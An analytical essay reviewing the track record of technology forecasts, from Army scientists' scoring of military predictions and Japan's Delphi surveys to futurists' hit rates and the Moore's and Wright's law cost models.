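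Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army marked the statements. Each had a doctorate and 20 to 30 years' experience. They could mark only statements in fields they knew, so each statement received four to ten marks, for a total of 637. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing mark, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence.

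| Category | Statements | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

Kott and Perconti combined the first four categories into a physical group, with an average of 0.65, and the last three into an information group, with an average of 0.87. (The category averages in fact imply 0.89 for the information group.)

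They then tested whether the difference could be due to chance. If a mark of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 30 of the 43 physical forecasts and 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded. If both groups were equally easy to forecast, a difference at least this large would appear about four times in a thousand (P = 0.0044). If a success requires a mark above 0.5, the totals are 27 of 43 and 32 of 38, and the probability rises to 0.035.

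These probabilities are probably too small, because the test treats the 81 statements as independent. Fourteen of them mention drones, and one advance in drones could have made many of those come true together. Kott and Perconti also seem to have formed the two groups after seeing the category averages, which makes it easier to find a difference. But Albright's earlier result had already given them a reason to expect this one.

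Some of the forecasts contradict each other. O'Hanlon predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on vehicles or aircraft, while Peters put both on aircraft. So at least two of the nine statements about weapons for targets in direct view had to fail. In the information group, O'Hanlon's forecast that battlefield networks would be unable to distribute images conflicts with a forecast of live video from soldiers' helmets. But contradictions explain little of the difference between the groups. If one statement in each of these three pairs scored zero, removing those three statements changes the averages to about 0.68 and 0.89.

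Kott and Perconti published their study in 2018, but the forecasts were for 2020, and some of the Army project's were for 2025. A device that was missing in 2018 could still have arrived in time, so the study may understate the accuracy of positive forecasts. It may also overstate the accuracy of negative forecasts, such as O'Hanlon's prediction that there would be no battery-driven battlefield vehicles.

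The forecasts also differed in difficulty, which is a bigger problem. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" was a safe forecast in the late 1990s, while a combat vehicle that could move through folds in the ground without touching it was a much bolder idea. Information technology may have a higher average partly because the forecasters took fewer risks with it. The study also did not count omissions, so its results don't show whether the forecasters missed more in one group than in the other.

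### Method, field and horizon

Fye and colleagues studied a much more varied collection of forecasts, in research that began as a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first round covered 310 verified forecasts. In a 2012 extension, analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them.

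Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, horizon and field, and the maturity and complexity of the technology. They found that only method and horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate about timing, but the events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened at some point.

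This fits the idea that knowing the engineering path is different from knowing the arrival date. An expert may know that a device is possible and which steps remain, but a measured trend shows how fast people have been completing such steps.

Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest. Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data, and field was not one of the two significant attributes, so their study is weaker evidence of a difference between fields than Albright's or Kott and Perconti's. New Space Economy suggests that computing and robotics produce more measurements. If so, part of the difference between fields comes from the forecasting method, because forecasters can extend a trend only if it has been measured.

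Longer-range forecasts appeared much less reliable. Kott and Perconti report that in Fye and colleagues' study about 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at 11 years or more. There is good reason to expect such a fall, because a longer horizon leaves more time for a budget cut, a new rival or a change in what buyers want.

However, a later study by the same team did not find the effect beyond ten years. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to score more long-range forecasts so that it could learn how far to trust them. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, taken from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. Under the same rule, which allowed an error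 of 30% of the horizon in either direction, about a third of forecasts succeeded at ten years and at 11 to 20 years, and 37% succeeded at more than 20 years.

Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. These long-range forecasts did about as well as the earlier study's short-range ones and far better than its long-range ones.

The choice of documents may explain the disagreement. Two NASA reports supplied 65 of the 435 forecasts that Mullins verified, and 52% of the NASA forecasts succeeded, compared with 32% of the others. NASA was forecasting its own field, where it could fund much of what it predicted. One of the reports also relied on quantitative trends, and it did better than the other. *The Year 2000* supplied 32 forecasts, some about subjects other than technology, and 12 succeeded.

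The window for counting a forecast as correct grows with its horizon, so forecasts with equal success rates can differ in precision. Someone who needs to know the date to within three years should expect a 30-year forecast to be less reliable than a ten-year one.

Mullins also confirmed part of the earlier finding about methods. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time and those based on expert opinion 17%, but almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which may explain their poor record. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better than guessing. Her test does not support this conclusion, because she tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and finding no evidence that it was worse does not show that it was better.

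Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the random-guess comparisons in both studies unconvincing, and argues that past lists can rarely show why some forecasts were more accurate than others. Nobody assigned methods or horizons at random. People may attempt long forecasts mainly for difficult technologies, in which case low scores at long horizons partly reflect how difficult the technologies were.

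### How much the scoring rules explain

Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 is more than five times Fye and colleagues' 14% for long-range forecasts. This is more surprising because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, while Kott and Perconti studied horizons of 20 to 30 years. The scoring rules must explain some of the difference, and we can estimate roughly how much.

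Partial credit adds at most seven percentage points to the average. Kott and Perconti gave 71 of the 81 statements a final mark of 0 or 1. The totals they report imply that seven of the other ten received exactly 0.5, so between 56 and 59 statements (69% to 73%) were marked entirely true.

The treatment of dates could matter much more, because Fye and colleagues leave out technologies that arrive too early for their window, while Kott and Perconti count them. For a forecast made in 1996 for 2020, 24 years ahead, the window would run from early 2013 to early 2027.

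Kott and Perconti did not record when each technology arrived. Suppose 70% of the forecasts came true and the arrivals were spread evenly over the 24 years. Only 30% of those arrivals would then fall within the window, in the last seven years or so. The success rate would drop from 70% to 21%, or slightly more if some of the missing technologies arrived between 2020 and 2027. Together with the loss of partial credit, this would account for 55 of the 62 percentage points separating the two studies.

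But the calculation depends on the assumed arrival dates. If most of the technologies appeared shortly before 2020, Fye and colleagues' window would exclude very few of them.

Mullins's data give a smaller estimate. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, 152 (36%) came true within the window and 236 (56%) had come true at some date. Ignoring the date completely therefore added 20 points, about a third of the difference between 14% and 76%. A rule like Kott and Perconti's, which requires arrival by the forecast date, would add less because some of the 236 came true after that date.

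So the treatment of dates and partial credit might explain anywhere from less than a third to almost 90% of the difference. The rest could come from the choice of documents or from what counted as arrival. Kott and Perconti did not require adoption, but they say Fye and colleagues tested for it.

A forecaster who describes a war in 2020 is predicting what armies will have by then, and may expect much of it to arrive years earlier. A high score for such forecasts is therefore evidence that people can predict which technologies will exist in 25 years, but very weak evidence that they can predict the year in which each will arrive.

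These problems affect comparisons between fields less, because each study applied one rule to all of its fields. A rule can still favour one field, as Albright's pass mark may have done, but this does not easily explain why computing or information technology scored higher than other fields in studies that used different rules.

### Path and market in computing

Albright's result shows that forecasts about computers and communication were more accurate, but not whether this was because of the engineering path or the market. Computing had both. Better and cheaper chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. On an experience curve, where unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sales help move the technology forward. Someone who extended the price trend in 1967 was therefore relying on continued demand as well as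 continued engineering progress.

The Bell Labs summary raises the question of whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, made computing more predictable than other fields. It may have, but the trend does not separate the effect of the engineering path from that of economic motivation either, because chip makers could keep up the pace only while they could solve the technical problems and customers would pay for the results.

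The other fields on Kahn and Wiener's list suggest that demand was not enough. People wanted better health and governments wanted better defences, yet at most about half of the forecasts in these fields came true. Governments threatened by nuclear missiles had a strong motive to buy inexpensive missile defence, but that forecast still received one of the worst marks. Nuclear excavation failed for a different reason. People already knew how to make nuclear explosives in 1967, but it was hard to find projects worth the contamination in places where the public would accept it.

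A government may want missile defence at one price but refuse it at ten times that price, so by Mowery and Rosenberg's standard these wants are only a rough guide to economic motivation.

Communications also stood out when Wang, in *Technological predictions*, looked through a book of forecasts that the magazine *Popular Mechanics* had printed between 1903 and 1970. His impression was that most forecasts made before 1950 had come true and most later ones had not, except in communications. He did not score them systematically, and the book's compiler had chosen them partly for entertainment. The older forecasts also had more time to come true.

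Wang thinks difficult engineering was only one reason the forecasts failed. Scientists overestimated how much people would want to eat fat made from petroleum and biscuits made from sawdust. Wang suspects that regulators would have stopped other ideas. Many predictions also depended on the very cheap energy that people in the 1950s expected from nuclear power. One wrong assumption about electricity prices could make forecasts fail in transport, housing and industry at once, even where the rest of the engineering path was clear.

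Kott and Perconti's study comes closer to separating the effect of the engineering path from that of the market, because the armed forces were the intended buyer for almost everything on its list. They wanted better guns and vehicles as well as better sensors and networks, but the average score was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. If demand were enough to make a technology arrive, the two scores should have been similar.

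However, companies and consumers were also paying for faster processors, better cameras and wireless networks, so the Army could build its information systems partly from components that others had financed. Few civilians needed electromagnetic guns, so the difference between the groups might reflect the size of the civilian market.

The category scores allow a rough check of this explanation. Few civilians needed jammers or microwave weapons either, so if the civilian market were decisive, cyber and electronic warfare should have scored lower than the other information technologies. The category scored 0.94, almost the same as sensing and well above command and control. But it had only eight statements, and its weapons also used civilian computers and electronics, so it is a poor test of whether military demand alone could have produced them.

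Civilian demand did not guarantee success for physical technologies. The platforms category averaged only 0.66, although it included hybrid power systems and hydrogen fuel cells, which car makers were also trying to develop. Comparing the statements about these technologies with those about purely military vehicles would be a more useful test, but Kott and Perconti did not publish a final mark for every statement.

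The distinction between physical and information technology is blurred. The physical group includes automatic target recognition and a missile that receives its target from a drone's sensors, while the information group includes electromagnetic pulse weapons. Weapons for targets out of sight, many of which depend on guidance electronics, scored 0.75. Weapons for targets in direct view, which included the lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 0.50. This difference fits the engineering path explanation, since a guided mortar round mostly combines existing kinds of device, while a laser that can shoot down an aircraft needs much more power in a small space. It also fits the market explanation, because civilian demand had already made the guidance electronics cheaper.

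To separate the effects of engineering path and economic motive, researchers would have to rate each forecast on both, using only documents from the time and without knowing whether it came true. None of these studies did so. The closest any came was Fye and colleagues' measure of technological maturity, which had no significant effect on accuracy. This is slight evidence against the importance of an engineering path, although maturity is not quite the same thing. For example, Hiram Maxim's steam engine was mature technology but gave him no path to a practical aeroplane.

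## Expert panels and individual futurists checked against events

Kahn and Wiener made their forecasts in a book they wrote together. Governments have also asked thousands of specialists when technologies will arrive, usually through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War to gather expert opinion without letting the most senior or persuasive person in the room decide the result. Each expert names the year in which they expect a technology to arrive. The organisers then send everyone a summary, often the median year and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and ask again.

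Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, brought the method to a wide readership. Their panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Most of the expert forecasts in Mullins's study, which had a 17% success rate, came from a 1964 report. That report could be Gordon and Helmer's, so their survey's record may be poor. But some of its subjects, such as population control, depend on politics as much as on engineering. About a decade later, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* noted some disenchantment with such studies. It proposed judging a forecast by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

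Repeating a survey brings experts closer to agreement but does not necessarily make their forecasts more accurate. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that a second round of a Japanese survey narrowed the spread of answers, especially on dates. For about 20% of topics, the expected date moved two or three years later. Between rounds the experts learned only what other experts thought, so the narrower spread does not mean they had better evidence.

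Some panels, such as William Halal's TechCast project with its roughly 100 experts, now work online without separate rounds. If such a panel keeps revising its dates, anyone checking its accuracy must choose which version to score, because a date revised the year before a technology arrives will usually be close to correct.

### Japan's surveys about twenty years later

Japan's government has an unusually long forecasting record, having run a Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has been responsible for the surveys since the fifth. Respondents judge how important each topic is and when it will come about over the next thirty years.

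*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that twelve expert panels reviewed the first five surveys in 2009. The panels judged about 70% of the topics fully or partly realised and the rest not realised.

That figure depends heavily on the partial successes. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, compares the surveys at similar ages:

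| Survey | Topics | Year checked | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey scores 68% if partial realisation counts as success, 10% if it does not, and 39% if it earns half a mark.

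The fall from 28% to 10% may partly reflect a change in the topics surveyed, so it does not show that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting. Topics that experts expected to be realised soon generally did better, and 未来工学研究所 found that these short-term topics made up 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth. The share of topics about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%, and assessors often marked these as partly realised because use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge. The mix of topics cannot explain the whole decline, since the second survey had more short-term topics than the first but fewer full successes.

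These percentages also do not measure whether forecasts came true on time. The panels did not compare expected years with actual ones, because they often could not establish when something had happened. The 2009 review counted a topic forecast for 1980 that came about in 2005 as a success. Conversely, some forecasts were not yet due when the assessors first checked them, 17 or 18 years after publication.

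Forecasts about the environment, safety, health and the life sciences had high realisation rates when partial successes counted, while those about information and communication technology did well on full realisation. Forecasts about transport and energy had low rates. The result for computing agrees with Albright's, but the result for health does not. Counting partial successes may explain the difference, because medicine often produces treatments that work for some patients and so partly fulfil a forecast.

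A later check, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), found almost the same total, with about 70% of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys at least partly realised. The researchers collected press releases and news articles as evidence, then asked specialists about the topics this evidence did not settle. The check included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised, which makes the 70% figure slightly more impressive.

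### Why the other topics failed

In the 2009 review, the panels also gave reasons for each failure. They could choose a technical problem, a social problem, cost, the arrival of another technology, or low need. Yokoo's examples include:

| Main reason | Topic | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problem | A vaccine against HIV | 2003 |
| Technical problem | Room-temperature superconductors in industrial products | 2008 |
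| Social problem | Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 2009 |
| Cost | Profitable mining of the deep seabed | 2006 |
| Another technology | A worldwide network of ISDN (digital telephone) lines | 2004 |
| Low need | Programming computers by voice | 1996 |

Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall. In medicine and health care, the panels cited them for more than 75% of the failures. Cost was also a major reason, and sometimes the leading one, in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, attributes about 30% of the communications failures in the fourth and fifth surveys to another technology.

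This is the most direct evidence so far that forecasts fail more often because a technology lacks an engineering path than because people lack a motive to build it. People wanted an HIV vaccine, and the panels blamed its absence on technical difficulty.

But the choice of topics favours that result. Experts are unlikely to propose many technologies they think nobody needs, so low need has little chance to appear as a cause of failure. The first two surveys had more topics with a social side, and social problems and low need accounted for a larger share of failures there. The balance between technical and other reasons for failure therefore depends partly on which topics the organisers included.

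A list of failures also cannot show that technical problems cause failure, because it leaves out how often the successful topics faced equally hard ones. In NISTEP's fifth survey, the experts expected technical constraints on 83% of topics and cost constraints on 32%, so finding technical problems behind most failures is not surprising.

Some of the reasons also combine path and motive. Deep-sea mining is unprofitable when the engineering costs too much relative to the price of metals, so either cheaper machines or higher metal prices could make it viable. The ISDN forecast was right that people would want to connect computers across the world, but it failed because they found another way to do it. A forecast that described the function instead of naming the technology would have been correct.

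"Low need" can also be a mistaken diagnosis. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern recalls that people used to explain the failure of the videophone, shown at the 1964 New York World's Fair, by saying that callers did not want to be seen. By 2012, Gwern's aunt was making video calls on her iPhone. Gwern concludes that the early videophones were not good enough. An assessor in 1990 might have attributed the failure to low need when the real problem was technical.

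The importance ratings avoid this hindsight problem because the experts gave them when they made the forecasts. The scored lists had no measure of motive recorded at the time, and these ratings come close to one. Across all five surveys, the importance index averaged 65.5 for fully realised topics, 67.2 for partly realised ones and 61.6 for unrealised ones. Unrealised topics had the lowest average in every survey. The topics whose failure the panels attributed to low need had also tended to receive lower ratings at the start.

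So motive seems to matter, though the differences are small. Importance ratings don't measure how much buyers would pay, and experts may rate a topic as important partly because they think it can be done. Information technology was an exception, because some topics came about despite low ratings. Progress there may have been cheap enough for even modest demand to fund it.

### Dates that moved and dates that were too late

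The surveys asked about some goals repeatedly, and the expected dates for a way to stop cancer spreading through the body kept moving later. In 1977, the experts expected one by 1993. In 1982, two groups of experts gave 1999 and 2003. In 1987 they gave 2002 and 2005, and in 1992 they gave 2007 and 2011. The ninth survey expected a drug to exist by 2023 and to reach general use by 2032.

For decades, forecasters predicted a cancer treatment in about 15 to 20 years. Demand remained strong and biologists learned more about how cancer develops, but nobody could list the remaining steps to a treatment. A forecaster who gives the same horizon every time is reporting that the problem is hard, and the predicted year adds little information.

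Forecasts about solar cells show how much the outcome depends on the wording. The 1971 survey forecast a material that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and the assessors counted this as realised. The 1987 and 1992 surveys forecast large cells of the same efficiency made from amorphous silicon, a form without a regular crystal structure, first by 1998 and then by 2004. Both forecasts failed. The ninth survey no longer named a material and specified only cheap, large, thin-film cells. The experts had earlier tied the goal to one material, though engineers might reach it with others.

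Some forecasts in the life sciences also gave dates that were too late. In the 1992 survey, the experts expected 46 life-science topics to be realised in 2010 or later, but the panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics arrived early.

This apparent pessimism again depends on counting partly realised topics as having arrived. The panels named thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that had arrived more than five years early, but had marked all of them as only partly realised. The thirteen included space tourism, a treatment for ageing, and artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought processes. A stricter panel could reasonably have called these three unrealised in 2009.

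Cloning is a clearer case. In 1971, the experts expected a technique for copying laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and in February 1997 scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. Yet in the sixth survey, conducted just before the announcement, experts forecast practical cloning of livestock for 2015. The 1971 forecast looks much better than the later one, despite its 29-year horizon.

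Neither impression is quite fair. Dolly was one laboratory animal, whereas the 2015 date was for practical use. The 1971 survey covered only the years up to 2000, so its median fell at the end of the range. Yokoo suggests that this date means only that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. Yokoo also uses the case to illustrate a weakness of the method, which is that a median hides the few experts who expect a breakthrough, even when they are right.

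### Three science-fiction writers

Individuals leave less evidence than national surveys, and people tend to remember the forecasters who were spectacularly right or wrong. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this bias by choosing forecasters famous for something other than forecasting. He remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were, and asked the research firm Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

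Arb's researchers used only the three men's non-fiction. They gathered about a third of it, 475 files of essays, books and interviews, and searched them for predictions over about eight weeks. They judged whether each prediction had come true and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction scored 1 if its content was already generally known, 2 if it matched expert consensus and 3 if it was speculative but in line with a trend. It scored 4 if it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to follow.

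Asimov was right about half the time when he predicted at least thirty years ahead. In 1964, for example, he predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and photographs as well as to see callers. He also expected televisions to be transparent cubes that showed ballet in three dimensions. Clarke was right about as often, but Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time.

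Karnofsky calls the three "mediocre" overall, but not hopeless. They made casual remarks, with no probabilities and little reasoning, and he thinks people who work harder at forecasting should do better. He admits there is no clear benchmark for a good score, so readers have to judge the difficulty of the predictions themselves. The difficulty ratings help, but the raters already knew what had happened, and it is hard to remember how strange a telephone with a screen seemed in 1964.

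Readers soon disputed the grades. Heinlein had predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this as correct. After a commenter complained, the data collector changed the grade to ambiguous, though the commenter wanted a clear miss. The collector agreed that most of the entries were far too vague to meet modern standards for forecasting questions.

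Arb's grader and the commenter also disagreed about Heinlein's 1949 claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door: "It's yours when you pay for it." The grader took this as a forecast of commercial travel between planets. The commenter read it as a claim that engineers could build the ships and lacked only the money. On that reading, the lack of passengers to Mars does not refute Heinlein, but his claim is hard to test because nobody has spent enough money to try.

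One reader also doubted that Karnofsky had avoided selection bias. A writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might never have been counted among the Big Three, so the group may over-represent people with reasonable foresight.

### Luu's futurists

The programmer Dan Luu reached a harsher conclusion with a different sample. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. He rated Patrick Dixon's predictions 10% accurate, Ray Kurzweil's 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku's 3%. He found most of John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score.

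Luu thinks these people applied a few big ideas to every subject without knowing much about any subject. Kurzweil's idea was that progress accelerates exponentially. In 2001, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long anyone can live.

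Luu makes a similar objection about computer chips. Kurzweil fitted a curve to past progress and predicted that it would steepen. Engineers at the time already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, because they knew what had produced the curve and which part of the process was nearing its limit.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Fye and colleagues that quantitative trends give the most accurate dates, because Luu complains partly that Kurzweil exaggerated the measurements before extending them and partly that he ignored known obstacles. A measured trend can be a good guide as long as the kinds of improvement that produced it are still possible, and an engineer is more likely than an outsider to know when they no longer are.

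To find out what accurate forecasters do, Luu added several people he remembered as having good records. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge at 50% and praised the early leaders of Microsoft for seeing which technologies would matter. He credited their detailed knowledge of computing and their habit of learning from mistakes.

The evidence for that explanation is weak because Luu chose the successful forecasters knowing that they had succeeded, which he acknowledges may have introduced bias. He did not count the engineers who knew their field equally well and were wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% by betting against rash predictions, which requires caution more than technical knowledge. Microsoft's leaders were also forecasting an industry they had the money to shape, much as NASA was when it forecast space technology.

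Luu also treats vagueness unevenly. He could not score Microsoft's forecasts because they had no clear dates, yet he calls their vision uncannily accurate. He gave Naisbitt and Toffler less credit for forecasts that were also too vague to score.

Luu and Karnofsky reach different results partly because they assessed different people. Luu's futurists became known for bold claims about the future, while Karnofsky's science-fiction writers did not. Differences in grading matter at least as much. Kurzweil's supporters claim that 86% of his predictions were correct or essentially correct. Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of them had cited and found a hit rate of 7%, while Karnofsky, relying on outside assessments of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, places him between "mediocre" and "fine". The figures do not all cover the same predictions, but they vary so widely that an individual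 futurist's hit rate is of little use without the graded list.

Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a 50% score on hard predictions is enough to show that it isn't. But a forecaster who is wrong half the time may be little help with Luu's question, which was whose methods deserve trust today.

### What is possible and when it comes

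Muehlhauser and Gwern both conclude that people correctly predict what is possible more often than when it will arrive. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser writes that futurists have judged technical feasibility far better than educated opinion in general, provided they respected known physics, but have often expected technologies too soon. He bases this on his impression from reading old predictions and histories, not on a systematic survey. Some of the futurists' apparent success rests on technologies not yet shown to be possible or impossible, which he judges partly by how informed opinion has shifted.

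Gwern's main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's researchers described much of what became ordinary life in the following decades, including powerful pocket computers. Yet few of them became rich from these ideas, because they were a few years too early or too late. Virtual reality took even longer to arrive, as people foresaw it in the 1950s, well before computers or screens were good enough.

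Funding could also lag behind the engineering. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, told an interviewer that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention. If he is right, a forecast based on the state of the engineering would have been several years too early.

The general claim is partly true by definition. A technology that arrives on time has also arrived, so dropping the date from a forecast cannot lower the hit rate. A prediction without a deadline can also stay unresolved forever, and Gwern's examples are mostly ideas that eventually worked. Only the size of the gap between the hit rates with and without dates is informative.

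Mullins's data give the best available estimate. Of the long-range forecasts in her data, 152 came true within the window around the forecast date, 84 came true outside it, and 187 had not come true. Almost two-thirds of the forecasts that came true were therefore roughly on time, and forecasts that had not come true outnumbered those that came true outside the window by more than two to one.

Some of those 187 may still come true, which would make them errors of timing, but the Japanese surveys suggest that many will not. Yokoo reports that as the surveys aged, more of the partly realised topics became fully realised, but the unrealised share stayed near 30%. That share should have fallen if the topics were only late.

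Forecasters can therefore foresee what will be possible more easily than when it will arrive, though neither is easy. The gap widens the more precise the date must be. Under Mullins's rule, a forecast twenty years ahead can miss by six years and still count as correct, but a company that launches six years early will probably run out of money.

The two accounts also differ about demand. Gwern thinks forecasters often recognise what people will want, while Muehlhauser found them poor at predicting which working devices would make commercial sense or become popular. They can both be right if forecasters recognise a general want, such as talking face to face at a distance, but cannot tell which product will satisfy it at a price people will pay.

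## Statistical tests on technology trends

A forecaster can predict that solar panels will halve in price without naming the improvements that will make them cheaper or the people who will buy them. The forecast requires only a record of past prices and the assumption that the trend will continue. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasts based on measured trends did well on timing, but the forecasts they compared differed in subject as well as method. Other researchers have applied the same few formulas to dozens of technologies, using only data from before a chosen year, and then compared the forecasts with later costs.

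### Two laws of falling cost

Researchers now use the name Moore's law for more than the doubling of components on a chip. The general claim is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × e^(−*μt*)

Here *C*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *μ* is the rate of improvement. A rate of 0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

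Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying how aeroplane makers' costs fell as they built more. In Wright's law, cost depends on *x*, the number of units that people have made so far:

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*w*)

*C*₁ is the cost of the first unit. The formula describes the experience curve, in which every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, which economists call a learning rate of 20%. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), Ford's Model T followed this curve quite well.

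Suppose a product costs $100 and has a learning rate of 20%, and its cumulative production has been growing by 30% a year. If this growth continues, cumulative production will double about every 2.6 years, and the cost will fall by about 8% a year to reach $43 after ten years. Someone with only the price record would measure the same 8% fall, apply Moore's law and also forecast $43.

If sales weaken and cumulative production grows by only 10% a year from now on, Wright's law forecasts a cost of $74 after ten years, while Moore's law still forecasts $43.

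Comparing forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law is a possible test of economic motivation. In Moore's law, cost depends only on time, while in Wright's law it depends on production, which continues only if somebody pays for it. If Wright's law gave much better forecasts, that would suggest that demand helps determine how fast costs fall.

### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power, with records covering 10 to 39 years. For each year in a record, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and measured how far its forecasts missed the later costs.

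Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The gap between the two was about a tenth of the typical difference between technologies.

This is because cumulative production had grown at a roughly constant percentage rate in almost every case. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws then become the same law, as in the example with 30% growth. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that when one law forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount, and that Wright's law was only slightly better.

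These results therefore can't settle whether demand determines how fast technologies improve. That would require data on technologies whose production stopped growing or fell, and Nagy and colleagues had few in which annual production dropped much. Even if Wright's law clearly outperformed the alternatives, the direction of cause would remain in doubt, because lower costs may also lead to greater production (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021, *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*).

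Nagy and colleagues also tested a rule based only on annual production, which captures the savings from running larger factories. It did worse at short horizons, so they concluded that producers also learn from experience. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well but gave large and erratic errors in its forecasts. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable numbers fits chance variation in past data.

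Wright's law also has a practical drawback, because the forecaster must first predict production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of this decade and $300 in 2040. The forecast assumes that the mass people send into orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year, its average rate from 2010 to 2025.

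The learning rate is uncertain too. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce estimates for solar power that range from 10% to 47% per doubling, depending on the data and period. After three doublings, a $100 product would cost $73 at the lowest rate and $15 at the highest. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that even forecasts with the same learning rate can differ materially, depending on assumptions such as whether makers of one design learn from the experience of those making another.

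### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the trend plus a random shock that carries over into all later years. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, the trend continues from the higher price.

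A forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate after the forecaster makes it, and the slope may be wrong because it comes from a limited number of years. With *m* years of price changes and a horizon of *τ* years, the average squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the slope. With five years of history, the formula gives 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it roughly triples between the two forecasts. With 33 years of history, the formula gives 32 at 20 years, which makes the typical error more than 40% smaller than with five years of history.

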